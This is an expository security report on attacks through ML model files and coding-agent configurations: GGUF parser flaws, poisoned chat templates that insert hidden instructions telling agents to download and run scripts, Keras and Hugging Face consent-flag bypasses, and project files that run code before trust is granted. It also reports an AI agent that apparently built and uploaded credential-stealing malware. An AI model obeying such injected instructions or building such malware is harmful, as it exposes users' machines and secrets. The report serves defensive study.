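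The flaws differ in severity. CVE-2026-33298 could make the program calculate a size of 4 megabytes for a tensor whose declared dimensions required exabytes, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-33298*, and the resulting overflow might let an attacker run code. CVE-2026-116840 only lets a file make the program read the wrong memory, which can crash it or reveal some data. The flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) just stops the program.

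The count of these flaws depends on which list is used. The Linux distribution Debian tracks 38 CVEs in llama.cpp, many of them in network features that a model file cannot reach. Its index has none of Archibald's five flaws or the four that appeared on 27 October 2026. vuln.today is more up to date but less reliable. Its summary of CVE-2026-33298 gives the build that fixed the flaw but also reports that no patch exists, so its accounts of the October flaws may also contain errors.

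Wang and colleagues attributed six of the flaws they collected to memory corruption while parsing a model file, and 28 to unsafe deserialization while loading one. They point out that the six occurred even in supposedly safe formats. Six is probably too low, since Archibald, Talos and Debian together list at least eleven CVE numbers from 2024 for the GGUF reader alone, even if some overlap. The deserialization flaws are easier to exploit, because an attacker who uses a memory error usually has to tailor the file to a particular build of the program, and loses access when the victim updates.

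### A fuzzing study that found nothing

In September 2026, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama reported much better results in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. They made targeted changes to dimensions, offsets, sizes and other fields in valid GGUF files, and the loader rejected every altered file. They also ran a fuzzer for 24 hours with tools that detect memory errors. It tested more than 12 million inputs without causing a crash or memory error, and no malformed file loaded.

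The researchers limit their result to the files, software configuration and method they used. They note that undiscovered flaws may exist elsewhere, and they do not claim that the parser is secure. They mainly wanted to know whether other people could recover a user's prompts, and they tested the loader first to rule it out as the cause of leaks they found later.

vuln.today's October entries justify this caution. CVE-2026-116840 affected every build from b5854, around the time of the July 2025 repair, until b11275, so the program that Ibrahim and colleagues tested probably contained it. A fuzzer can easily miss such a flaw, because only a few 64-bit numbers out of 18 billion billion make the rounding wrap to zero. Applegate and Kellas's pickle fuzzer had the same weakness. The study is still useful evidence that simple mistakes like those of early 2024, which a fuzzer should find quickly,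 have become rare.

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* treats errors in the GGUF code as vulnerabilities, but also advises users to run every untrusted model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

### A program among the settings

The chat template joins a conversation's messages into one text and adds the markers the model learned during training to show who wrote each message. Models use different markers, and a model given the wrong ones often answers badly, so publishers ship a template with the weights.

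A GGUF file stores the chat template as an ordinary text value in its metadata. The GGUF reader handles it like the model's name or licence, as a length followed by that many bytes. A Jinja parser later reads those bytes as a program. The checks in the GGUF specification therefore don't show what the template will do.

Jinja templates can insert values, test conditions, loop over lists, change text and define macros, which are reusable, named pieces of template. Publishers need much of this because a typical template loops over the messages, adds a standard introduction if the user has not written one, and describes the tools an agent may use. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) calls the templates Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. Jinja's loops always end because they go through a finite list, but a macro can call itself.

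By Rice's theorem, no checker can always determine whether some conversation would make a given template insert a particular sentence. Most real templates are short enough for a person to read, but few people read them. Elliott complains that users scan the weights, which never run, and overlook the template, which runs on every prompt.

### What a sandbox removes

Jinja was designed for Python programs, and in its ordinary mode a template can access the Python objects that the program passes to it. From almost any object, a template can follow internal attributes to the rest of the interpreter and run any code. This did not matter much when programmers wrote their own templates, but it became a vulnerability once programs began to take templates from downloaded models.

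CVE-2024-34359, from May 2024, is an early GGUF vulnerability involving chat templates. The package llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, read the chat template from the file's metadata and ran it in Jinja's ordinary, unsandboxed mode. A GGUF file could therefore run code on the victim's computer even if its tensors were harmless and the reader parsed it correctly. Version 0.2.72 switched to Jinja's sandboxed mode.

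Untrusted prompt templates can also come from files other than GGUF. Wang and colleagues found seven flaws in which a program ran such a template without enough protection. One was CVE-2024-2952 in LiteLLM, a program that gives applications a common interface to many language models. LiteLLM took the template from a model's `tokenizer_config.json`. Publishers often put the template in that file, or in `chat_template.jinja`, when they distribute a model as safetensors.

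Jinja2's sandboxed mode blocks the internal attributes that lead from an object to the interpreter and refuses to call functions marked as unsafe. A stricter version also prevents a template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives. C++ programs such as llama.cpp use their own template engine, which does not use Python, so attacks that go through Python objects do not work there.

The template engine is another parser that reads untrusted input. vuln.today lists CVE-2026-18581, in which a malformed template stops llama.cpp. The flaw has a severity of only 1.9 out of 10, but llama.cpp's developers had not fixed it when vuln.today recorded it in August 2026. As of early 2026, llama.cpp's security policy did not count flaws in the folder containing this code as vulnerabilities, so they were to be reported as ordinary bugs.

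A sandbox cannot stop a chat template from writing text into the prompt, because that is the template's purpose. A template can add an instruction that the user never sees, and the model may follow it. If the model controls an agent that can run commands, the instruction can have the effects that the sandbox was supposed to prevent, because the sandbox does not restrict the agent.

### The Malspark scan

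Researchers demonstrated poisoned chat templates before anyone reported them in real attacks. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) credits the security company Pillar Security with the first demonstration, in July 2025. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some of the templates stayed inactive until a particular phrase appeared.

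Düzgün's project, Malspark, then searched Hugging Face for real cases, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 had GGUF files, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Five repositories, from two accounts, were malicious, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November.

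One account had hidden a Windows program after the last tensor in two model files. GGUF readers load only the parts of the file that the tensor descriptions point to, so the model worked normally and the readers displayed no warning. The files' chat templates made the model start its answers with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it. Loading the file did not start the program. The reference reader for safetensors rejects files with surplus bytes, so a program can't be hidden this way in that format.

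The other account's three repositories used the chat template without a hidden program. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. Such a template works equally well beside a safetensors file. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün could not obtain the script to find out what it did.

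The attacks in both accounts worked without a parser bug. Their templates used only features that Jinja allows, so they work even on a fully patched reader. The malicious effect depended on a few lines of text in one metadata field, not on the tensors, so Malspark's tool can rebuild a clean file from an infected one without changing the weights.

The first account uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. People who downloaded the models before then have the hidden program but not the command that starts it. Checking the templates at upload would have found nothing, so a hub has to examine each new version of a file.

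Five of 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000, a much lower rate than earlier sweeps found for malicious models in general. The comparison is loose because the scan looked for particular kinds of tampering and could miss others, and its total covers one format on one day. The evidence doesn't support the title's figure of more than 2,400 victims, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many users ran the command or had an agent that followed it.

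Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. Faisal reports that it did so for breaches of its content policy, and that an independent count had reached 2,807 downloads by 28 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed through the Hugging Face API that all five were disabled on 29 November. On the same day, Ollama's public library still offered a copy of one of them, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by matching its checksum to the one Malspark had published. Removing a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

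The hub's usual scanners gave little protection. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files in Düzgün's tests. KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, malware scanning covers only files under 2 gigabytes. The four models Ibrahim and colleagues used, which are typical of what people run at home, are 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes in size.

Faisal passes on the advice to pin a reviewed template before loading an unfamiliar model and never to run a command because a model printed it. The first measure works because the template is separate from the weights, so a user can replace a stranger's template with the original developer's. This is harder for modified models, whose publishers sometimes have good reasons to change the template. All five malicious repositories advertised modified models.

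## Model formats and configurations that name code to run

The poisoned chat templates carried their instructions inside the GGUF file. A configuration file can also do harm by naming code stored elsewhere, such as a function in an installed library or a script in the same repository. The loader imports the named code and often runs it. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes do the same thing, so a plain JSON file can be as dangerous as a pickle if its loader accepts any name.

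Developers usually put this feature behind a consent flag, a setting that decides whether the loader may run code chosen by the file's author. Keras's `safe_mode` blocks such code by default, and `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries permits it only when the user sets it to true. A flag protects the user only if the loader checks it on every path that leads to outside code, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly found paths where Keras and Hugging Face's libraries did not check it.

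### Keras and its Lambda layers

Keras is a Python library for building neural networks from ready-made layers. The `config.json` inside a `.keras` file lists the model's layers and their settings. To rebuild the model, Keras finds each layer's class by the name in the file and creates the layer with the listed settings. Most models need only the classes that come with Keras.

A Lambda layer in Keras lets a programmer use any Python expression as a layer, for example one that halves every number it receives. Keras has no class for that expression, so it saves the expression's bytecode, the compiled form that Python executes. Rebuilding the layer means running bytecode that the file's author supplied.

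GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* has one entry for 2024, a code injection flaw in versions before 2.13. Version 2.13 introduced safe mode, which blocks Keras from rebuilding a Lambda layer from bytecode. The first CVEs against safe mode, from Digregorio and colleagues, appeared in 2025, and many more followed.

| Record | What safe mode did not cover | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
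| CVE-2025-1550 | The configuration could name any Python function as a layer | Before 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A Lambda layer could call functions inside Keras, including one that turns safe mode off | Before 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored the flag when it loaded older HDF5 files | Before 3.11.3 |
| GitLab advisory, 2025 | A layer that wraps a PyTorch model could run code | 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 |
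| CVE-2026-1669 | A weight file could refer to other files on the computer | Up to 3.13.1 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A layer could load a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the archive | Before 3.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Keras treated an unset flag as if the user had turned it off | Before 3.15.0 |

In CVE-2025-1550, Keras checked only that the name in the configuration referred to a function, so a function that starts other programs passed the check. The developers responded with an allowlist of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras. But Keras's own modules contain functions not written with hostile callers in mind. One of them turns safe mode off, so a file could disable the protection while Keras was loading it. Keras fixed this in version 3.11.0, according to GitLab's record of CVE-2025-8747. It now accepts only objects of a type it marks as saveable and also blocks several internal functions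 by name.

The HDF5 flaw had a simpler cause. Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` but never passed it to the code that reads this older format, and it didn't warn the user. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix this and told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed, as the team had said they might, and extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

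The flag can be on, off or unset, and it is unset when a program rebuilds a layer without going through the main loading function. CVE-2026-12481 arose because the check for Lambda layers treated the unset value as permission, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026). Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* reports that this affected ordinary commands such as the one that copies a model. Version 3.15.0 fixed the check for Lambda layers, but GitLab lists the same mistake in that version for the layer that wraps PyTorch models.

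### Reading files without running code

Keras's safe mode only restricts how objects are rebuilt. Keras stores weights in HDF5, a scientific data format that lets an array's numbers be stored in a different file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes how a malicious weight file could use this to make Keras read any file the user can read and load its bytes as tensor values. Someone who later sees the model's output, or a saved copy of the model, can recover the bytes.

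This flaw also needed several repairs. HDF5 has more than one way to refer to another file. GitLab lists a later entry for virtual datasets, which combine data from several files, in Keras versions up to 3.13.2. Another entry covers external links in versions up to 3.14.0, where two functions did not use the helper code that rejects such links. A separate 2025 advisory concerns a layer that turns words into numbers. Its vocabulary setting could be a file path or a network address, so loading a model could make Keras read a local file or contact a server.

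Users must approve each unfamiliar type before loading a Skops file. Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws in which Skops showed the user one value and acted on another. In CVE-2025-54412, for example, Skops validated a module name together with a function name, but then looked the function up in a fixed module. The user could approve a harmless-looking name while the loader called something else. Both flaws are parser differentials within a single program. In a third flaw, the Skops function that writes a model's documentation loaded the file with joblib, which uses pickle, if the file was not a ZIP archive. Skops 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed the three flaws.

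Users seem to trust these flags. Digregorio and colleagues showed four short loading scripts to 53 people who load or share models and asked how comfortable they would be running each, from 1 to 10. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number who worried about code execution from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only option raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0, although it restricts the loader far more. Part of the difference may come from the word "safe". The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, but the effect of safe mode was large.

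Fixes also spread slowly. After the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most of the newer ones.

### TorchScript, SavedModel and ONNX

Some formats store the model's computation as well as its weights, so a program can run the model without the code that defined it. The danger depends on which operations that computation can use.

PyTorch's TorchScript format stores a program in a restricted form of Python, along with pickled data. PyTorch runs the program in its own interpreter. The program can loop and branch, so by Rice's theorem no checker can always tell what it will do. It cannot import arbitrary Python modules, so it can do less than an unrestricted pickle, but it can use the operations that PyTorch provides and exploit bugs in the interpreter. Such bugs let TorchScript files bypass the weights-only option before PyTorch 2.6.0.

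SavedModel stores a graph of TensorFlow operations. The Keras flaw CVE-2026-1462 shows that such a format is hard to combine with a consent flag. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) explains that a `.keras` file could give the path of a SavedModel, which Keras would load even in safe mode. The attacker's operations ran later, when the user ran the model. Safe mode had examined the outer file, but the code was in the graph that the file referred to. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting keras package, versions [,3.14.0)* (2026) recommends version 3.14.0 or later.

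ONNX also stores a graph, but its operations come from a fixed list of mathematical functions. A developer can add an operation, but the file supplies only its name, and the user has to install the library that implements it. Digregorio and colleagues quote the scikit-learn documentation, which calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models. However, many scikit-learn models have no ONNX equivalent, and the documentation recommends the format only for running a model, since the original Python object is lost. Thoemmes's text puts ONNX among the formats safer than pickle, but his table lists it as able to carry code execution exploits. The text fits the format's design better.

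ONNX's best-known flaws involve file paths. ONNX uses Protocol Buffers, which limit a single message to 2 gigabytes, so a larger model keeps its tensors in separate files and records their paths. The `onnx` package for Python followed paths that led out of the model's folder, so a crafted model could make it read other files on the computer. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2022-25882, in version 1.13.0, but a bypass of the fix, CVE-2024-27318, affected versions up to 1.15.0. In version 1.17.0, a crafted path could make the package overwrite a file outside the folder during saving (CVE-2025-51480).

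The Diffusers flaw in which a safetensors index led outside the model's folder had the same cause. A path can leave a folder in several ways, such as through a reference to the parent folder or a link on the disk, and a check for one of them misses the others. Loaders can avoid the problem by accepting only plain file names in the model's folder and refusing links.

### Python files beside the weights

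Loading a Hugging Face repository can run code even if its weights are stored in safetensors. If Hugging Face's Transformers library does not include a model's architecture, the `auto_map` field in `config.json` can link the library's general loading classes to Python files in the repository. Transformers downloads and imports these files, and their code runs with all the user's permissions.

Transformers does this only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true or agrees when prompted. By setting the flag, the user consents to everything in the repository's code. The flag does not limit what the code may do, and nobody checks the code when the user sets it.

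Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. About two thirds of these were text-generation models. New ones rose from fewer than a hundred a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a prominent model with custom code. Its repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

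The researchers collected 128,487 Python files across the five platforms and found that a loader could reach 67,009 of them. Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure habits in Python code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for minor issues such as using a kind of check that Python can skip. Semgrep, a similar tool, flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe deserialization. The researchers also searched for known malware signatures, but the matches were mainly markers of file types and virtual machines. The code therefore looks careless more often than malicious. However, the study cannot rule out malicious repositories, because pattern matching would miss a new or well-hidden attack.

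Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners (ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the same repositories, and none flagged any of the code that would run when a model was loaded. These tools mostly examine stored model files. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms ran custom code in a sandbox.

The researchers also read 612 developer discussions of the flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some developers believed that the flag only let the library load descriptive information. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means requesting one fixed version of a repository. Pinning protects a user who has read the code from receiving a later, malicious version, but it doesn't show that an unread version is safe.

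### Code that ran without consent

On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security published a flaw in Transformers that attackers could exploit even when `trust_remote_code` was false. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a model's configuration file could set an internal field that chooses how the model computes attention, the operation that relates words to one another. If the value was the name of another repository, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it. The library had copied every field from the file into its own settings, including those meant only for internal use.

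The user saw no warning. The flaw affects only computers with the optional `kernels` package, which fetches fast versions of a model's operations (Underhill, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, 2026). OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. The narrower range is more plausible, since the flaw depends on a feature that the library's early versions probably lacked. Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March, three months before the announcement (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026).

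OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a related flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images and contains another model. When loading the inner model, Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration, which overrode the user's refusal to run remote code.

In July 2026, Zafran Security described three such flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library gets about seven million downloads a month.

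| CVE | Severity | How the check and the loading differed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader turned a missing setting into a file name and ran that file, which the check did not look for |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The check and the loader could see different versions of the repository |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check ran only during download, or looked at a different repository from the one with the code |

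All three arose because Diffusers checked for custom code in its download function but imported the code elsewhere. In one variant of CVE-2026-44513, which Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes, the user loaded one repository and took custom code from another. The check passed because it examined the first repository's files, and Diffusers then ran the code from the second. In another variant, the user loaded a copy already on the disk, so Diffusers skipped the download function and its check.

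OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes a timing flaw in Diffusers, which validated a repository and later loaded a folder whose contents could have changed in between. Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, and only on a first download, so an attacker would rarely catch a particular victim. On a popular repository, though, a brief change would catch some of the many people downloading at that moment. Pinning a commit prevents this attack because a fixed version cannot change between two requests.

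GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* notes that the load succeeds and returns a working model, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that imports the code. Every path to an import, including any added later, now passes through the check.

In September 2026, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reported a milder flaw, CVE-2026-80047. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it as note VU#456290. A repository can include its own script for generating text. Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 copied this script to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user said no, the library did not run the script but left it in the folder where it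 keeps downloaded code.

CERT/CC warns that a program might later run the leftover file during a load the user does trust. This would require a further mistake, so the flaw is less serious than the Diffusers ones. Other loading functions in Transformers prompt the user before downloading any code, which shows that the developers knew the right order and missed one function. CERT/CC had contacted Hugging Face on 4 August and knew of no fix when it published the note. It advised users to check the folder periodically and delete any unexpected files.

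### A malicious repository with no weights

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported an attack that relied on users setting the consent flag rather than on bypassing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published what looked like an adjusted version of a small Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which collected passwords, access keys and other secrets from the user's computer and uploaded them to a repository the attacker controlled.

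The repository repeated the attack in two pickle files and added a chat template that tried to escape Jinja's sandbox. In recent software, PyTorch's weights-only default blocks the pickles, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. The Python files only required the user to set `trust_remote_code` to true.

Five hours later, the same account published a model that had Python files but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The repository contained no pickle files for a scanner to check. An attacker could get past a simple check for missing weights by adding a harmless safetensors file.

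JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran its own malware 14 seconds after the first upload and so published its own access keys and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had collected data from a real victim. The case shows how easily someone can produce such repositories, although this attempt seems to have failed.

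### How adapters refer to a base model

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a weight matrix W in the base model by adding the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank r of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. This small size makes adapters easy to train and share. The constant α sets the strength of the change.

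PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, saves two main files. One holds the matrices, now usually in safetensors, though older adapters use pickle. The other, `adapter_config.json`, lists the adapter's rank and strength, the layers it changes, and the name of its base model. The program that loads the adapter must find the base model, check that the matrices fit its layers, and apply them.

The reference to the base model is the part that most resembles the flaws above. It is a repository name, or sometimes a folder path, and does not by itself identify the contents. The repository's owner can change those contents after the adapter's author has tested them with the adapter. If a loader fetches the base model automatically, the adapter's author chooses which repository the user opens next. Checking the adapter's own files does not cover that repository, so the loader has to apply its rules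 for custom code there too. Diffusers failed to do this for custom pipelines in CVE-2026-44513.

LLaMA-Factory, a popular program for adapting language models, had a flaw in how it loaded another file that can accompany an adapter. Some training methods add a value head, a small extra layer that estimates how good an answer will be. LLaMA-Factory looked for the value head's weights in the saved model's folder and loaded them with unrestricted pickle, so anyone who could make the program open a folder of their choice could run code on its server. Storing the adapter's main weights in safetensors would not have prevented this. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53002, in version 0.9.4 by turning on PyTorch's weights-only option.

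A program has more to check in an adapter than in a full model because the adapter's two files come from one author and must fit a model from another. The shapes of A and B depend on the base model's layers, so the program cannot finish validating the adapter until it has the base model's header or configuration. A strict schema for adapters could list every permitted field and identify the base model by its checksum.

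### Consent flags or no code at all

A loader can require a consent flag before it runs code from a file, as Keras and Transformers do, or it can have no way to run such code. The case for flags is that new architectures need new code. If Transformers dropped support for custom code, the 36,697 repositories that contain it would not load through the library until someone added their architectures. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers who want to avoid the flag already copy repositories and edit the Python files by hand. These developers still run a stranger's code but no longer receive corrections to it.

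Flags have had a poor record as a defence over the past two years. Keras's safe mode failed because of a function name, an internal utility, an old file format, an outside graph and an unset value. In Transformers and Diffusers, the check failed because of an internal field, a nested model, a second repository and a gap of a third of a second. Each fix was sound but covered only a path that somebody had already found. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues, in reference to Keras, that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible".

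That conclusion is too broad if it means that no loader can be safe. The Keras failures came mostly from a loader that could resolve names in a large body of Python code. A loader that accepts only a short, fixed list of layer names, each tied to one class with checked settings, is much easier to make safe. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, needs no code in its JSON files because all its models share one structure. But its documentation recommends pickle to people who need to save training settings along with the model, and loading a pickle file can run code.

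Where the flag has to stay, the flaws suggest that the check belongs at the step that imports the code, where Diffusers now has it. An unset flag has to mean no. The loader must accept an answer only from the user, never from the downloaded file, and it should ask before it writes anything to disk. It should also load the same fixed version of the repository that it checked.

The choice also depends on who is loading the model. A company that runs a few established models on its servers loses little by refusing custom code, since Transformers includes most popular architectures. A researcher who tries new architectures every week needs custom code, and an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys is better protection than the flag. Some model leaderboards, which run many strangers' models to compare them, forbid submissions that need the flag. Developers have also asked Hugging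 Face to add popular custom architectures to the library, which would replace strangers' scripts with code that the maintainers have reviewed.

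## Agent configurations and messages between agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands, read part of their configuration from the project folder the user opens. Opening a stranger's project with a coding agent is therefore much like loading a stranger's model, because in both cases someone else's files help determine which programs start.

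### What a configuration holds

Most coding agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools, such as a database search. A server can be remote and reached over the network, or it can be a local program that the agent starts on the user's computer. A local server's definition therefore has to name the program to start.

The table lists the main parts of a project's configuration. It draws on Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and on vulnerability records for the code editor Cursor.

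| Part | Contents | What interprets it | What a strict schema could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Which actions need the user's approval | The agent's ordinary code | Everything, if the rules allow only a few fixed values |
| Tool server definition | A program to start, with its arguments and settings | The agent's ordinary code | The form of the entry, but not what the program does |
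| Hook | A command to run at a set point, such as the start of a session | The agent's ordinary code | The form of the entry, but not what the command does |
| Environment values | Named settings for the programs that the agent starts | Those programs | Names and types, but not their effect |
| Rules file | Instructions in prose, such as coding conventions | The language model | Little beyond length and encoding |
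| Skill | Prose instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with commands | The language model and the agent's ordinary code | Little beyond length and encoding |

A tool server definition or a hook can start any program, so by Rice's theorem no checker can always determine what that program will do. Environment values are hard to judge because each program interprets the names it recognizes in its own way. Datadog's researchers conclude that a denylist of dangerous names will always be incomplete. The pickle scanners' lists failed for the same reason.

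Any text is a valid rules file, so checking a file against a grammar cannot distinguish an instruction to run a command from one to indent with spaces. Rules files can therefore contain prompt injections, text that leads a model to follow an outsider's instructions. The malicious chat templates of November 2026 exploited the same weakness.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61592* (2025), a flaw in Cursor's command-line version let a project's settings override some of the user's own and permit shell commands. A prose rule in the same project could then prompt the model to run one. Cursor's developers issued a patch for this flaw that also fixed CVE-2025-64109, in which the program started a project's tool server without warning the user (CVELogic's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025)).

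### Code that ran before the user agreed

When a user first opens a folder, coding agents commonly ask whether the user trusts it, and they apply the answer to the whole project. In the flaws below, the agent acted on a project's files without asking, or applied the user's answer to something the user had not considered.

| Record | Agent | What the agent did | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | Ran a project's code before the user answered the trust question | 1.0.111 |
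| CVE-2025-65099 | Claude Code | Ran the package manager Yarn, which could run code named in the project's settings | An automatic update |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Claude Code | Let the project's settings switch off the trust question | 2.1.53 |
| CVE-2026-40068 | Claude Code | Used an unchecked project file to decide whether the user already trusted the folder | 2.1.84 |
| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | Let the model create a settings file without approval | 1.3.9 |
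| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | Kept the user's approval of a tool server after its command changed | 1.3 |
| CVE-2025-61260 | Codex | Loaded a project's tool servers without confirmation | Disputed |
| CVE-2026-12537 | Gemini CLI | Trusted every folder when it ran without a user present | 0.39.1 |
| CVE-2026-12957 | Amazon Q | Ran a project's commands once the user trusted the folder | Language Servers for AWS 1.65.0 |

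GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and Tenable's *CVE-2025-59536* attribute the first flaw to a bug in the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that the second flaw could let code run even when Claude Code was only checking Yarn's version, because Yarn reads the project's settings whenever it starts.

Git, the version control program that most software projects use, caused the same problem on a larger scale. One of its settings names a command that Git runs to help find changed files, and a project folder can contain that setting. Agents call Git at startup, which runs the command. In September 2026, the company Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents, four of which had no fix at the time, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). *The repo someone sent you can run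 code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Claude Code ran the command before the user accepted the trust prompt, and that Alibaba's Qwen Code ran it before the user logged in. OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day as Manifold's findings. Heaton's warning applies to projects received as a ZIP file or a shared folder, because an ordinary Git download creates new settings instead of copying the sender's.

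In two of the Claude Code flaws, a project's files could affect whether the agent asked the user to trust the project. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* describes a settings file that put the agent into a permissive mode, after which it skipped the trust question. OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a project file that pointed to a folder the user had already trusted, so the attacker had to know or guess such a folder. Hugging Face's Transformers library had a similar flaw because it read the value of `trust_remote_code` from a downloaded file.

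INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, which asked for approval before the model edited a sensitive settings file but not before it created one. A prompt injection could therefore make the model write a configuration that started the attacker's program, even in a project with no malicious settings at the start.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), the record for the Codex flaw, lists version 0.23.0 as vulnerable, but Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports that 0.23.0 fixed the flaw. Users can avoid this uncertainty by running a later version.

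Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, trusted folders automatically when it ran without a user, for example in an automated system that reviews code changes from strangers. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Google now requires someone to mark the folder as trusted beforehand, so owners of existing systems must change those systems before they will load project settings again. The same update made Gemini CLI enforce its list of permitted commands in a mode that skips approval prompts, where it had ignored the list.

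Not every vendor treats these problems as vulnerabilities. In *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Cursor fixed another such flaw within three days and then closed the report as informative.

### What a yes covers

Users can also agree without knowing what they have agreed to. Claude Code asked "Do you trust the files in this folder?" until Anthropic changed the wording in September 2025. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the question did not make clear that answering yes let the agent execute those files without asking again.

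AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) points out that the user had to trust the folder before the Amazon Q flaw could be exploited. But the security company Wiz reported that Amazon Q did not ask for separate consent to run tool servers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fix added a prompt for this, so a developer can now reject an unfamiliar server before its command runs. AWS recommends version 1.69.0, which is later than the one in the table and also stops links in a project from leading outside the trusted folder.

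A project can change after the user has approved it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes how a collaborator on a shared Cursor project could get a harmless tool server approved and then replace its command. Cursor fixed this, but Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that approval in Codex and Gemini CLI also remained in effect after the configuration changed. OpenAI closed Mindgard's report as informational, and Google closed it as intended behaviour.

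Since version 0.129.0, Codex has checked for changes to hooks by computing a checksum of each hook's exact definition, and it skips a hook until the user reviews it. The checksum doesn't cover any script that the definition refers to, so an attacker could change the script and keep the approval. The Datadog researchers also found that the review applied only to hooks. In their tests, a local tool server in a trusted project started before the user typed anything. In Claude Code, a project's environment values could change which program the agent's own startup commands ran.

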